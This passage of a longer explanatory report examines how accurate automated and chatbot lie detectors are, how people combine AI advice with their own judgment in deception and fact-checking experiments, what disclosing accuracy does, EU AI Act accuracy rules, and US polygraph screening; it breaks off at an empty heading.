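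These programs turn a statement into numbers, such as how often it uses certain kinds of words, and learn which numbers are associated with lying. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled results for 3,653 such programs from 25 years of research. Their average accuracy was 74.4% where half the statements were lies. If the insurance clerk followed such a program in half of their disagreements, the clerk would be correct about 64% of the time.

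Psychologists who score statements by hand with a checklist of verbal signs reach about 70%. Loconte, Festor and colleagues therefore suspect a ceiling of 70% to 75% on what anyone can get out of the words. Newer technology has not raised it. After adjustment for other differences between the studies, large language models were right 78.7% of the time and older statistical methods 79.9%. (Both figures are above the 74.4% average at least partly because they include datasets with unequal numbers of truths and lies, where a high score is easier to get.)

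Even 74% may be too high, because many researchers could not be sure which statements were lies. Only 36 of the 289 reports used statements that someone could check, such as descriptions of a video. In another 110, researchers told people to lie or be honest and trusted them to do it, and accuracy was about six percentage points higher than with checkable statements. In 75 reports, researchers inferred which statements were lies, sometimes from the impressions of human raters. A program trained on such impressions learns to predict which statements people will judge to be lies, whether or not they are.

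The programs also performed poorly when one kind of statement was much more common than the other. With a 90–10 split, they were right 83.6% of the time, whereas always giving the more common answer would have been right 90% of the time.

### Why accuracy falls on a new kind of statement

A program trained to detect lies picks up any difference between its truthful and deceptive examples, even one unrelated to lying. Fake hotel reviews are the clearest case, and 42% of the reports used fake reviews of some kind. One program classified about 95% of hotel reviews correctly. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, point out that the genuine reviews usually come from guests and the fake ones from paid writers who never saw the hotel. The program may therefore have learned to recognize writers who had been to the hotel.

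That skill would mislead the clerk. A driver who exaggerates the damage really was in the accident, so the claim is full of first-hand detail and the program would tend to classify it as honest.

In the pooled results, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 76.4% when programs were tested on a different dataset from the one they learned from. The drop in ordinary use could well be larger, since a "different dataset" may just be a second collection of hotel reviews. Only 24% of the models were tested this way. A supplier who advertises 80% accuracy has probably measured it on statements like the training examples, so the clerk can't tell from that figure whether the program will be a good advisor on car accidents.

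### Chatbots

In the 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, Markowitz and Levine had the model act as thousands of separate judges. Its best result, 57.7% for feelings about friends, is a little above the human average. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in another of the studies the model judged 85.8% of lies correctly but only 19.5% of truths. With equal numbers of lies and truths, that is 53% accuracy overall, compared with 50% for someone who called five in six people liars at random.

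Tekip's *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* reproduces an abstract containing the worst accuracy figure. With a realistic share of lies, the model was right 15.9% of the time on interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. Most people in such a sample are honest, so the model must have accused nearly all of them of lying.

The newest test is *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, August 2026), which collected 39,200 judgements of 700 statements from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The statements included denials of cheating, opinions about friends, court testimony and hotel reviews. The models judged each one in the light of seven theories of deception, and half the time they could first look up passages from the researchers' own writings on the theory. They were right 54.5% of the time with the passages and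 54.6% without, about the same as people.

The choice of theory hardly affected accuracy, but it greatly affected how often the models judged statements to be lies. Models given the theory that honest people offer details someone could check judged 32.2% of statements true, while models given Levine's truth-default theory judged 88.1% true. If accuracy was 54.5% in both cases and half the statements were lies, models using the first theory would catch about 72% of lies and clear 37% of truths, while those using the second would catch 16% and clear 93%. On the clerk's 1,000 statements with 100 lies, the first would miss 28 lies and accuse 570 honest people, and the second would miss 84 lies and accuse 67. A supplier could therefore make a harsh advisor lenient by rewriting its instructions, and a test on equal numbers of truths and lies would show no change in accuracy.

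None of these four models is among the strongest of late 2026, so a stronger one may do better, but there are two reasons to doubt that it would do much better. First, models that reason at length before answering have not solved the problem. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) compared eight models over 4,800 judgements and found the reasoning models less prone than the others to judge statements true, but more prone than people. Several advanced models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, did well on truths and poorly on lies. Second, a short statement may not contain enough evidence, if liars and honest people write much alike.

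Newer models could have a real advantage when they can check a story against outside facts, which they can't do in these tests. Checking a story against the garage's invoice, for example, would be a different and much easier task than judging the story alone.

GPT-4o also did better when its instructions included labelled examples of truths and lies, according to a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues that Markowitz and Levine cite. It reached nearly 80% accuracy on testimony from real trials but was only slightly above chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. The trial result is hard to interpret because researchers generally treat the court's decision as the truth about who lied.

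A person who pastes a claim into a chatbot currently probably gets advice about as accurate as their own judgment. A program trained to detect lies can be 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on the kind of statements it was trained on. The next question is how much of that advantage remains when a person makes the final judgment.

### People who overrule a better program

Kleinberg and Verschuere collected 1,640 descriptions of plans for the coming week. Honest writers described their own plans, while liars presented someone else's plan as their own. A program that counted words in 93 categories correctly classified 69% of the statements not used to train it.

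The researchers then asked 586 people to rate these statements on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive), paying them 25p for each correct judgement. For one group, the slider started in the middle. For a second group, it started at the program's rating and could be moved anywhere. A third group also started at the program's rating but could move the slider by at most ten points. None of the participants knew how accurate the program was.

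| Who decides | Lies caught | Truths cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 76% | 60% | 69% |
| People alone | 24% | 78% | 50% |
| People free to change the program's rating | 25% | 76% | 51% |
| People limited to ten points | 60% | 74% | 67% |

When people could move the slider freely, their verdicts matched the program's on 46.8% of statements, about the same as the 47.1% for people who had never seen its ratings.

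Kleinberg and Verschuere blame truth bias, and note that people shifted lies further towards "truthful" than they shifted true statements. But that pattern could arise without truth bias, because the program had already rated lies as more deceptive, so anyone who ignored its rating had to move the slider further back for lies. Small changes were often enough to reverse a verdict, since 180 of the program's 325 ratings lay within ten points of the middle. On these doubtful cases, the program was right 62% of the time, compared with 55% for people who could adjust its ratings freely.

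The ten-point limit preserved nearly all of the accuracy but changed the mix of errors considerably. On the clerk's 1,000 statements, the program alone would miss 24 lies and wrongly flag 360 honest people. People who could adjust its output slightly would miss 40 lies and wrongly flag 234 honest people. Many insurers would accept 16 more missed lies to avoid 126 false accusations.

### Confident accusations

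Perhaps these judges ignored the program because they didn't know how accurate it was. The clerk's claim comes from an experiment in which Loconte and colleagues told people that the program was right either 54% or 89% of the time. Each person judged ten accounts, half of which contained lies. Participants saw the program's verdict on a scale from −50 (lie) to +50 (truth), where the distance from zero showed its confidence, and they answered on the same scale.

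On average, people rated an account 19 points more truthful than the program did when its verdict was "lie", but only five points less truthful when its verdict was "truth". The accuracy label had a modest effect. After a "lie" verdict, the gap was 22 points for the program labelled 54% accurate and 17 points for the one labelled 89% accurate.

People's judgments were further from a good program's when the program was more confident, especially when its verdict was "lie." The researchers had expected the opposite, and they concluded that people reject confident accusations.

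Some of the growth in the gap is arithmetic. Someone who always goes halfway from zero to the program's rating answers −5 when the program is at −10, a gap of five points, and −20 when it is at −40, a gap of 20. The gap grows even though the more confident verdict moved them more, so a growing gap doesn't show that confidence put anyone off. The difference between the two verdicts is better evidence. When the researchers ignored the direction of the gap, it grew with confidence for "lie" verdicts but not for "truth" verdicts, so people do seem to have gone along with confident "truth" verdicts more readily than with confident "lie" verdicts.

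The researchers used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well people separated lies from truths. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen truth, so 0.5 is what guessing would score and 1 is perfect.

| Program | Program alone | People with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Right 89% of the time | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Right 54% of the time | 0.54 | 0.57 |

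People with the good program did much worse than they would have by copying its answers. Those with the poor program did slightly better than it did, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.06). Loconte and colleagues call the 0.76 an accuracy in their discussion, but it is not the proportion of answers that were correct.

The experiment had no group without a program, so it can't show directly how much the good program helped. Unaided viewers in a different lie-detection task scored 0.53. If these readers would have scored the same on their own, the good program moved them about 60% of the way from 0.53 to its own score, which is a large effect given the claim that people reject such advice.

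Participants received a flat fee, and an accusation had no consequences for the writer. If both sides had had money at stake, participants might have followed the program more closely or become even more reluctant to accuse.

### Flags before and after

The viewers who scored 0.53 took part in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's experiments, which used the British game show *Golden Balls*. In the final round, two contestants talk and then each secretly choose "split" or "steal" for a prize that averaged more than £13,000. If both split, they share the prize. If only one steals, that contestant takes it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Nearly all of them promise to split, but 46% then steal.

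Viewers predicted contestants' choices correctly 53.5% of the time. A program was right 65.6% of the time on contestants outside its training data, using their facial expressions, voice, words and age, along with the size of the prize. It was more accurate than about nine in ten viewers.

In a second experiment, 597 people in three groups watched 20 clips. For two of the groups, the researchers flagged four clips in which the program had rated the contestant very likely to steal or very likely to split. One of these groups saw each flag before the clip, and the other saw it after. Three of the four flags were right, but viewers did not know that.

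| Clips | No flags | Flag before | Flag after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged "likely to steal" | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Flagged "likely to split" | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Not flagged | 55.0% | 58.1% | 55.6% |
| All 20 | 54.4% | 59.2% | 55.4% |

The first column gives accuracy on the same clips without their flags. Overall accuracy was 4.8 points higher when the flags came before the clip and one point higher when they came after it, though the one-point gain is not significant.

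About half of the 4.8 points is luck. The group with early flags was also three points better on clips without a flag, and was already ahead before it saw its first flag. After allowing for this, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy estimate that early flags raised accuracy by 14 points on "steal" clips and six points on "split" clips. Since only a fifth of the clips had flags, this works out to about two points across all 20 clips.

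The researchers attribute the effect of timing to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes. Viewers who read "likely to steal" first watch for signs of a thief and find some, while those who have already made up their minds compare the flag with their own opinion and give it less weight. Consistent with this, when asked how they had judged flagged clips, 71% of viewers who saw flags first described trusting the program or combining its advice with their own view, compared with 35% of those who saw flags afterwards. Laziness is a less likely explanation, because both groups spent about the same time on each clip.

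Timing did not change how accurate people thought the flags were. They expected the flags to be right about 60% of the time, but the ones they saw were right 75% of the time. They put their own accuracy at 58% to 61%. Low expectations of the advisor probably made people somewhat less accurate here, unlike in *To Tell the Truth*.

Early flags make a good advisor more useful because they prompt viewers to look for signs of a thief. They would also make a poor advisor more harmful, because viewers who look for those signs will find some in honest contestants too.

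### When a person with an AI beats both

People with a good program did not clearly outperform the program alone in any of these experiments. This is common outside lie detection too. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people or AI alone.

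The result depended on who was better to start with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Two tasks from one research team, with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy, make the contrast plain:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
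|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

To be more accurate than both the AI alone and people alone, a person with AI advice has to follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing the AI's mistakes. For example, someone who knows birds can look again and see that a bird the AI called a finch isn't one, but rereading a hotel review may not help someone tell whether the AI judged it correctly.

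It also helps if the person and the AI make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Groups of doctors and AI models together were more accurate than either alone because their different errors cancelled out.

In lie detection, a program and people can make different errors without that difference being useful. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's data, the program, the unaided people or both were right on 86% of statements. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would therefore have scored 86%, compared with 69% for the program alone. But that person could still have reached about 85% if coin flips had replaced the people's judgments. The people's errors differed from the program's mainly because the people were close to guessing.

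#### Feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the meta-analysis is too pessimistic. They found that only ten of its 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With this feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12 standard deviations), and without it they did slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations may mostly make people trust the AI more unless they can find out whether it was right.

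No study in the set varied feedback within one experiment, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Feedback may also help less in lie detection. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy told some of their unaided viewers what each contestant had done, those viewers did not become more accurate over 20 clips. Feedback might still teach people how far to trust a program, which is easier to learn than how to detect a lie.

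### Too much trust in one experiment, too little in another

Readers of the *To Tell the Truth* transcripts followed a poor advisor too much, while the people in this section followed good ones too little. These look like opposite failings, but they can come from the same habit. The table extends to other experiments the earlier calculation of how far people's accuracy moved towards the advisor's:

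| Experiment | Did people know the accuracy? | Own accuracy | Advisor's | Final | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Tell the Truth*, poor advisor | No | 30% | 20% | 26% | 0.46 |
| *To Tell the Truth*, good advisor | No | 37% | 60% | 48% | 0.46 |
| Weekend plans (von Schenk and colleagues) | No | 47% | 67% | 57% | 0.49 |
| *Golden Balls*, flag before | No | 52% | 75% | 64% | 0.52 |
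| *Golden Balls*, flag after | No | 52% | 75% | 55% | 0.13 |
| Plans for the week, free slider | No | 50% | 69% | 51% | 0.05 |
| Accident and surgery accounts | Yes, 89% | 0.53 (assumed) | 0.90 | 0.76 | about 0.6 |

(The *Golden Balls* rows cover flagged clips only, and the last row uses AUC. Allowing for the luck described above lowers the 0.52 to about 0.44. If von Schenk and colleagues' judges were really at 50% alone, their share is 0.38.)

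Most of these people moved their judgements roughly halfway towards the AI's advice. The same person can therefore over-rely on a poor advisor and under-rely on a good one without changing their behaviour.

The two low values need another explanation, and the answer format may be part of it. Both come from experiments in which people answered on a scale. A viewer who raises the chance of stealing from 30% to 45% after seeing a "steal" flag has been influenced by the flag but still counts as predicting "split". Readers of *To Tell the Truth* could not move partway. The format can't fully explain the low values, because viewers who saw flags before the clip used the same scale and moved much further.

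The tasks also differ in whether following the advice means making an extra accusation. In *To Tell the Truth*, switching to the AI's pick never adds one. When people judge one statement at a time, following a "lie" verdict often does, and people are reluctant to accuse. That reluctance fits how Loconte and colleagues' participants treated the two verdicts, but not the *Golden Balls* results, where late flags moved viewers' estimates by about eight points towards "steal" and only four towards "split". The reluctance may not have appeared there because predicting that a contestant on an old television show will steal is milder than accusing a stranger of lying about their surgery.

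## What telling people the accuracy does

In most of these experiments, people moved about halfway towards the AI's verdict whether the AI was good or poor. Telling them how often the AI is right, known as accuracy disclosure, could let them follow a good advisor more closely and ignore a poor one.

### When a disclosed figure changes the result

Telling people an advisor's accuracy replaces the figure they expected with the true one. In the model of Bhattacharya and colleagues, this changes what a person does only if the person's own accuracy falls between the two figures. The game-show results roughly fit the model, since disclosure seems to have reduced the loss from the poor advisor and made little difference with the good one.

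People also need to know their own accuracy, which nobody tells them. Game-show participants greatly overestimated theirs. Suppose the insurance clerk is right 54% of the time but believes it is 65%, and expects 75% accuracy from a program that is right 60% of the time. If the program's true accuracy is hidden, the clerk follows its advice and is right 60% of the time. If it is disclosed, the clerk concludes that the program is less accurate than they are, ignores it, and is right six percentage points less often. This can happen when the program's accuracy is higher than the clerk's but lower than the clerk's estimate of their own.

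A supplier could reduce this risk by showing the program's accuracy alongside that of people working alone on the same claims. This may not persuade everyone, since Loconte and colleagues' participants rated themselves slightly above a program they knew was right 89% of the time.

### A choice of ten systems

Users of real products also have to choose which AI to ask. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a small artificial market to test how disclosure affects that choice. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions: ten about whether a mark on the skin was cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine or written by a paid writer who had never stayed there. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, whose answer they saw only afterwards. A right answer earned 30 coins,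 worth about 10p, whoever gave it. After every decision, participants learned whether the answer was right, then got ten new systems.

The study used ten simulated systems. Good ones were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were bad, depending on the group, and participants knew only that the number of bad systems would stay the same.

Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy label of roughly 65% or 90% for each system. Every good system had the high label, but so did one in three of the bad ones, as can happen when a product trained on poor data does well in tests but fails on real cases. The last group, which faced nine bad systems, also saw a label for data quality, and every bad system could be identified from the two labels together. This group had 30 members, and the other six had 50 each.

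| Bad systems | Labels shown | Accuracy from always delegating | Delegated decisions that went to a bad system | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | None | 68% | 32.1% | |
| 3 of 10 | Accuracy | 81% | 5.5% | +12 points |
| 6 of 10 | None | 45% | 56.6% | |
| 6 of 10 | Accuracy | 65% | 34.6% | +8 points |
| 9 of 10 | None | 23% | 92.2% | |
| 9 of 10 | Accuracy | 34% | 84.5% | +3 points (not significant) |
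| 9 of 10 | Accuracy and data quality | 90% | 7.7% | +30 points |

(The third column is a calculation for someone who delegates every decision and picks at random among the systems with the best labels. The last column compares each group with the one that faced the same number of bad systems and saw no labels, with coins converted into percentage points.)

The researchers assumed that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own, in which case they should always delegate when three systems are bad. When six are bad, they should delegate only if they can see the accuracy label, and when nine are bad, only if they can see both labels. People without the data-quality label delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. They adjusted in the right direction, but much too little, even though they had feedback after every decision.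 When asked how many systems were bad, people guessed too high if the answer was three and too low if it was six or nine, and their guesses barely improved.

The accuracy label made no significant difference to how often people delegated. It helped them because they chose better systems when they did. With six bad systems, two of the six that had a high label were bad, so nobody could expect to do better than 33% by using the label, and people came very close (34.6%). With nine, three of the four highly rated systems were bad, and people did about ten points worse than the 75% that the label allowed. Erlei and colleagues put these shortfalls at 15 and 55 points, apparently because they divided the number of wrongly labelled systems by all ten systems instead of by those with a high label. Much of the label's weakness in the worst market therefore came from the label itself, since most of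 the systems it recommended were bad. (With three bad systems, people did better than the label should allow, 5.5% against one in eight, and the paper doesn't explain how.)

The paper's estimates suggest that the accuracy label made up for nearly two thirds of the harm done by doubling the number of bad systems. Without labels, people who faced six bad systems were about 39 coins worse off per ten decisions than people who faced three. People who faced six with the label were still 14 coins worse off than people who faced three without it. The paper therefore slightly overstates the label's effect when it describes it as strong enough to offset the doubling.

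#### Fully informed people who still decided alone

The group with both labels could identify the one good system every time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Always delegating to that system would have earned them 810 coins on average. They earned 147 fewer, which means they were right about 74% of the time instead of 90%.

Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted AI, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Lack of feedback is not one of them. The 57.7% is also a rough figure, because this group had only 30 people. But full disclosure did raise the share of people who delegated all ten decisions in a task, by 24 percentage points compared with no labels.

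The paper gives no separate percentages for hotel reviews, the task closest to lie detection. It reports that people who were better than the available systems at judging reviews delegated fewer of them. This tendency was significant when three or nine systems were bad, and the accuracy label did not strengthen it. People seem to have had some idea of how they compared with the AI, perhaps because they could see their results.

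These numbers call for caution mainly because the bad systems were so bad. Each question had two possible answers, so a system that was right 15% of the time did much worse than guessing. If the bad systems had guessed, someone who always delegated to a system chosen at random would have been right 78%, 66% or 54% of the time, depending on how many systems were bad. Opaque systems would then have done almost no harm to people who were right 55% of the time alone, though disclosing accuracy could still have helped them find the good systems.

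### How a true figure can mislead

As with the highly rated bad systems in this experiment, a program's published accuracy may not hold for the user's cases, for example when a lie detector is given a new kind of statement. This matters less when the published accuracy is far above the user's own. A program that was right on 80% of test statements could be 25 points less accurate on statements about car accidents and still be slightly better than the clerk. One that was right on 60% would be no better than the clerk after a drop of six points.

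A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which errors the program makes. Von Schenk and colleagues' program was right on 67% of statements, and a clerk who reads "67% accurate" beside a "lie" verdict may conclude that there is a 67% chance the driver is lying. If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, the program would call 505 statements lies and be right about 81 of them. The probability that the driver is lying would therefore be 16% after a "lie" verdict and 4% after a "truth" verdict.

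The clerk would most like to know those two percentages, but the supplier can't calculate them without knowing how common lies are among the insurer's claims. To find out, the insurer would have to investigate a random sample of claims, including those the program labeled honest. Checking only the flagged claims would show how many accusations were right, but not how many lies the program missed.

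The seller usually chooses which test to publish. Suppose a program guesses by flipping a coin, and its maker tests it on ten sets of 50 statements, half of them lies. The program has about a two in three chance of scoring at least 60% on one or more of the sets. An advertisement that mentioned only the best set would be true, but it would lead buyers who believed it to expect a program that detects lies better than most people do.

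### Will good sellers disclose without being made to?

Erlei and colleagues based their experiment on a theory that the economist George Akerlof published in 1970, about markets in which only sellers know the quality of their products. Akerlof called a bad product a "lemon", American slang for an unreliable car. Buyers who can't recognise a lemon will pay only what a product of average quality is worth. If good products cost more to make, their sellers can't cover their costs at that price and leave the market. Average quality then falls, and the price falls again.

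According to a well-known argument, sellers will prevent this themselves by disclosing their accuracy. Suppose ten suppliers sell lie detectors with accuracies of 50%, 55% and so on up to 95%, and none publishes a figure. Buyers expect the average, 72.5%, so the five suppliers above this average gain by publishing. Buyers then expect 60% from the five that are still silent, so the suppliers at 65% and 70% publish too. The expected accuracy of the rest falls to 55%, so the supplier at 60% publishes, and then the one at 55%. Only the worst supplier stays silent, and buyers can infer its accuracy from that. Economists call this process unravelling.

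Disclosing accuracy works only if it is inexpensive and buyers can verify it. Verification is hard in lie detection because it requires statements known to be true or false, which even researchers often lack. Sellers can also publish only the favorable results, or describe the product in such a complicated way that buyers give up trying to understand it. Erlei and colleagues note that AI suppliers can do this with benchmark scores.

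Buyers must also treat silence as bad news, and they may not. Game-show participants who saw no accuracy figure expected the AI to be right 56% of the time, which is far from assuming the worst. (They had no reason to think that anyone was withholding a figure, so this is only a hint of how buyers would behave.)

Research reviewed by Erlei and colleagues supports compulsory disclosure in other markets. Food companies with healthy products tend to publish nutritional information voluntarily, while those with unhealthy products often don't. Compulsory labels change what people buy. Hygiene grades for restaurants improved hygiene and moved customers towards the better places. But public ratings in healthcare also led some providers to select their patients. The supplier of a lie detector could similarly program it not to judge difficult statements, which would raise its published accuracy but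 leave the clerk without help on the cases where it would be most useful.

### Explanations, opposing arguments and a first guess

An AI could give its reasons and let people judge them. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, using claims that other people had written to be hard to check, half of them false. The task was fact-checking, not lie detection, but people still had to choose between trusting an AI and trusting themselves. Eighty people judged 20 claims each. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw a verdict and a short explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote from the same passages. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

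| What people saw | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

The explanations raised accuracy as much as the passages did and took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have become suspicious. Even when the quotation or reasoning was wrong, many wrote that the explanation had looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia.

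The AI would have to be right more than about 70% of the time for people to do better with explanations than with passages, assuming the figures for right and wrong verdicts stayed the same. ChatGPT was a little above that, which is why the two groups finished level. The threshold is approximate because each group had only 16 people.

The experiment doesn't show whether the explanation or the verdict misled people, because no group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation. Other evidence is mixed. In the studies that Berger, Burton and colleagues analysed, explanations seemed to help only where people learned the right answer after each case, and the clerk seldom learns it. The clerk would also find an explanation harder to check than Si and colleagues' participants did. An explanation such as "This account lacks sensory detail" may be true of a claim without being a sign that the driver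 lied.

#### Arguments for both answers

Si and colleagues gave another group two explanations for each claim, one arguing that it was true and one that it was false. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that Neptune had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT's argument against it counted proposed future missions as visits and treated having 14 moons as contradicting having more than 13. A reader who sees such an argument next to a sound one may notice which is better.

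This significantly reduced over-reliance on wrong explanations, but people were no more accurate overall than those who read only the passages. Part of the reduction may have occurred because this group saw no verdict to follow. Adding the passages to the ordinary explanation also reduced over-reliance, but it didn't make people more accurate than the passages alone did.

The passages are the safest of the three kinds of help compared here, because people who read them did better than people without help both where ChatGPT was right and, by a small margin, where it was wrong. The clerk's equivalent of a passage is the garage's invoice, so a program that finds the invoice and shows it to the clerk may be more useful than one that argues about whether the driver's wording is suspicious.

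#### Judging before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Golden Balls* viewers who had already watched the clip resisted the AI's flags, which made them less accurate because most flags were right. The same resistance would have protected them from poor flags.

Judging first is not enough to prevent harm, though. Everyone in the game show gave their own answer before they knew an AI was involved, and users of the opaque poor advisor still lost 4.6 points.

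Under the formula for the effect of advice, halving the follow rate for all advisors halves both the loss from poor ones and the gain from good ones. An insurer that has reason to think its program is worse than its clerks would do better to switch the program off than to lower the follow rate. Disclosing accuracy, by contrast, can lower the follow rate for poor advisors alone, if the figure is right for the cases at hand.

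### What European law requires

Under *Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, suppliers of "high-risk" systems must state the level of accuracy and the relevant measures of it in the instructions for use. *Article 13* requires the instructions to give both the accuracy found in testing and the accuracy "which can be expected". The second figure addresses the problem of unrepresentative tests, at least on paper. Neither article requires a lie detector's supplier to report missed lies and false accusations separately.

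The Act classes AI "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk in two areas, provided that other laws allow their use. The first is law enforcement, where the entry reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya covers tools used by the police or on their behalf. The second is migration, asylum and border control. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives the example of a system that analyses a traveller's answers and behaviour during an interview and shows the border guard a "supplementary credibility indicator". A program that only transcribes or translates the interview falls outside the category.

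According to the AI Act Service Desk, software that transcribes police interviews and flags changes in tone or speaking pace is not a polygraph-like tool if it draws no conclusion about truthfulness. It may count as emotion recognition, which has its own rules. But an officer who believes that liars speak faster could still treat a flagged increase in pace as a sign of lying.

#### Dates

None of these accuracy duties applied yet in early December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that include polygraphs, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A border agency that buys a lie detector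 before December 2027 could therefore use it until August 2030 without a declared accuracy.

The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. A guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, names the draft standard that will cover accuracy. Until that draft is finished, suppliers have no agreed European method for producing the accuracy figure they will have to declare.

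#### Who gets the figure

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, the information goes to "deployers", the organisations or people who use a system in their work, so a border agency would receive the accuracy figure in its instructions. The article doesn't require the figure to appear beside each verdict, where Erlei and colleagues recommend putting it, so a guard may see only the credibility indicator. It also doesn't require anyone to give the figure to the traveller, who has the strongest reason to dispute a false accusation. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, part of the Act's non-binding introduction, urges suppliers to present performance figures clearly and without misleading statements.

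The insurance clerk's program is in neither polygraph category, because an insurer settling a car claim is not enforcing the law or controlling a border. The same is true of a chatbot that someone uses at home to check a suspicious message. Separate transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*. These duties concern whether people know they are dealing with an AI or with material an AI made, and do not require a chatbot's supplier to tell users how often it is right about lies.

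## Where poor advisors are used to judge truth

Officials and ordinary people already consult lie-detection tools that have no reliable accuracy figure. Of these, the polygraph has the longest record of use. It measures heart rate and other bodily processes while someone answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. An official who receives a verdict of "pass" or "fail" is in much the same position as the insurance clerk with the marker, even though a polygraph isn't an AI.

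### Polygraph screening

Some US agencies use the polygraph to screen employees who are not suspected of any particular wrongdoing. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for this use and found very little. All 57 studies behind its accuracy estimates concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. In those studies, the polygraph separated liars from honest people much better than chance, but far from perfectly.

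The Council expected lower accuracy in screening, where the questions are vaguer. An employee may not know whether they have ever revealed classified information to someone without authorization. Screening job applicants is harder still, because the employer wants to predict future behaviour from answers about the past.

Nobody has properly measured how many lies screening misses. The Council found only one field study directly relevant to job applicants, and it was flawed. Field studies often had no independent way to establish who had lied. An agency learns that a spy passed screening only if the spy is discovered some other way.

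To show what screening can achieve at best, the Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90 (the AUC explained earlier), which is better than it expected of a real polygraph. The agency can set such a test to be suspicious or lenient:

| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
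| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the suspicious setting, the agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies. The lenient setting is right about more than 99.5% of employees but misses most of the spies. (A machine that passed everyone would be right about 99.9%.)

Passing the lenient test is also very weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. Before the test, 10 in 10,000 employees are spies. Among those who pass, about 8 in 10,000 are, compared with about 2.4 in 10,000 when the test is on the suspicious setting.

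#### False security

The Council warned that officials who trust the polygraph too much may relax other safeguards, such as periodic reinvestigations of staff. Suppose those safeguards alone would catch five of the ten spies. If the agency adds the lenient test, and the test's errors are unrelated to those of the other safeguards, it catches six. If it also stops checking people who pass, it catches only two, fewer than it would without the test. The test therefore helps the agency only if it treats a pass as weak evidence and keeps its other safeguards.

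However, one argument for letting people overrate the polygraph is that someone who believes in it may confess before the test or never apply for the job. The Council thought this benefit was probably real, and that it comes from people's beliefs about the polygraph, whatever its accuracy. Disclosing the true accuracy could therefore reduce the benefit. Readers of the game-show transcripts got no such benefit from overrating their advisor, because the contestants didn't know that an AI would judge them.

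The Council still concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on to screen employees. It advised agencies that use the test anyway to treat a failed result only as a reason to investigate further. The US Department of Energy later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

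#### Aldrich Ames

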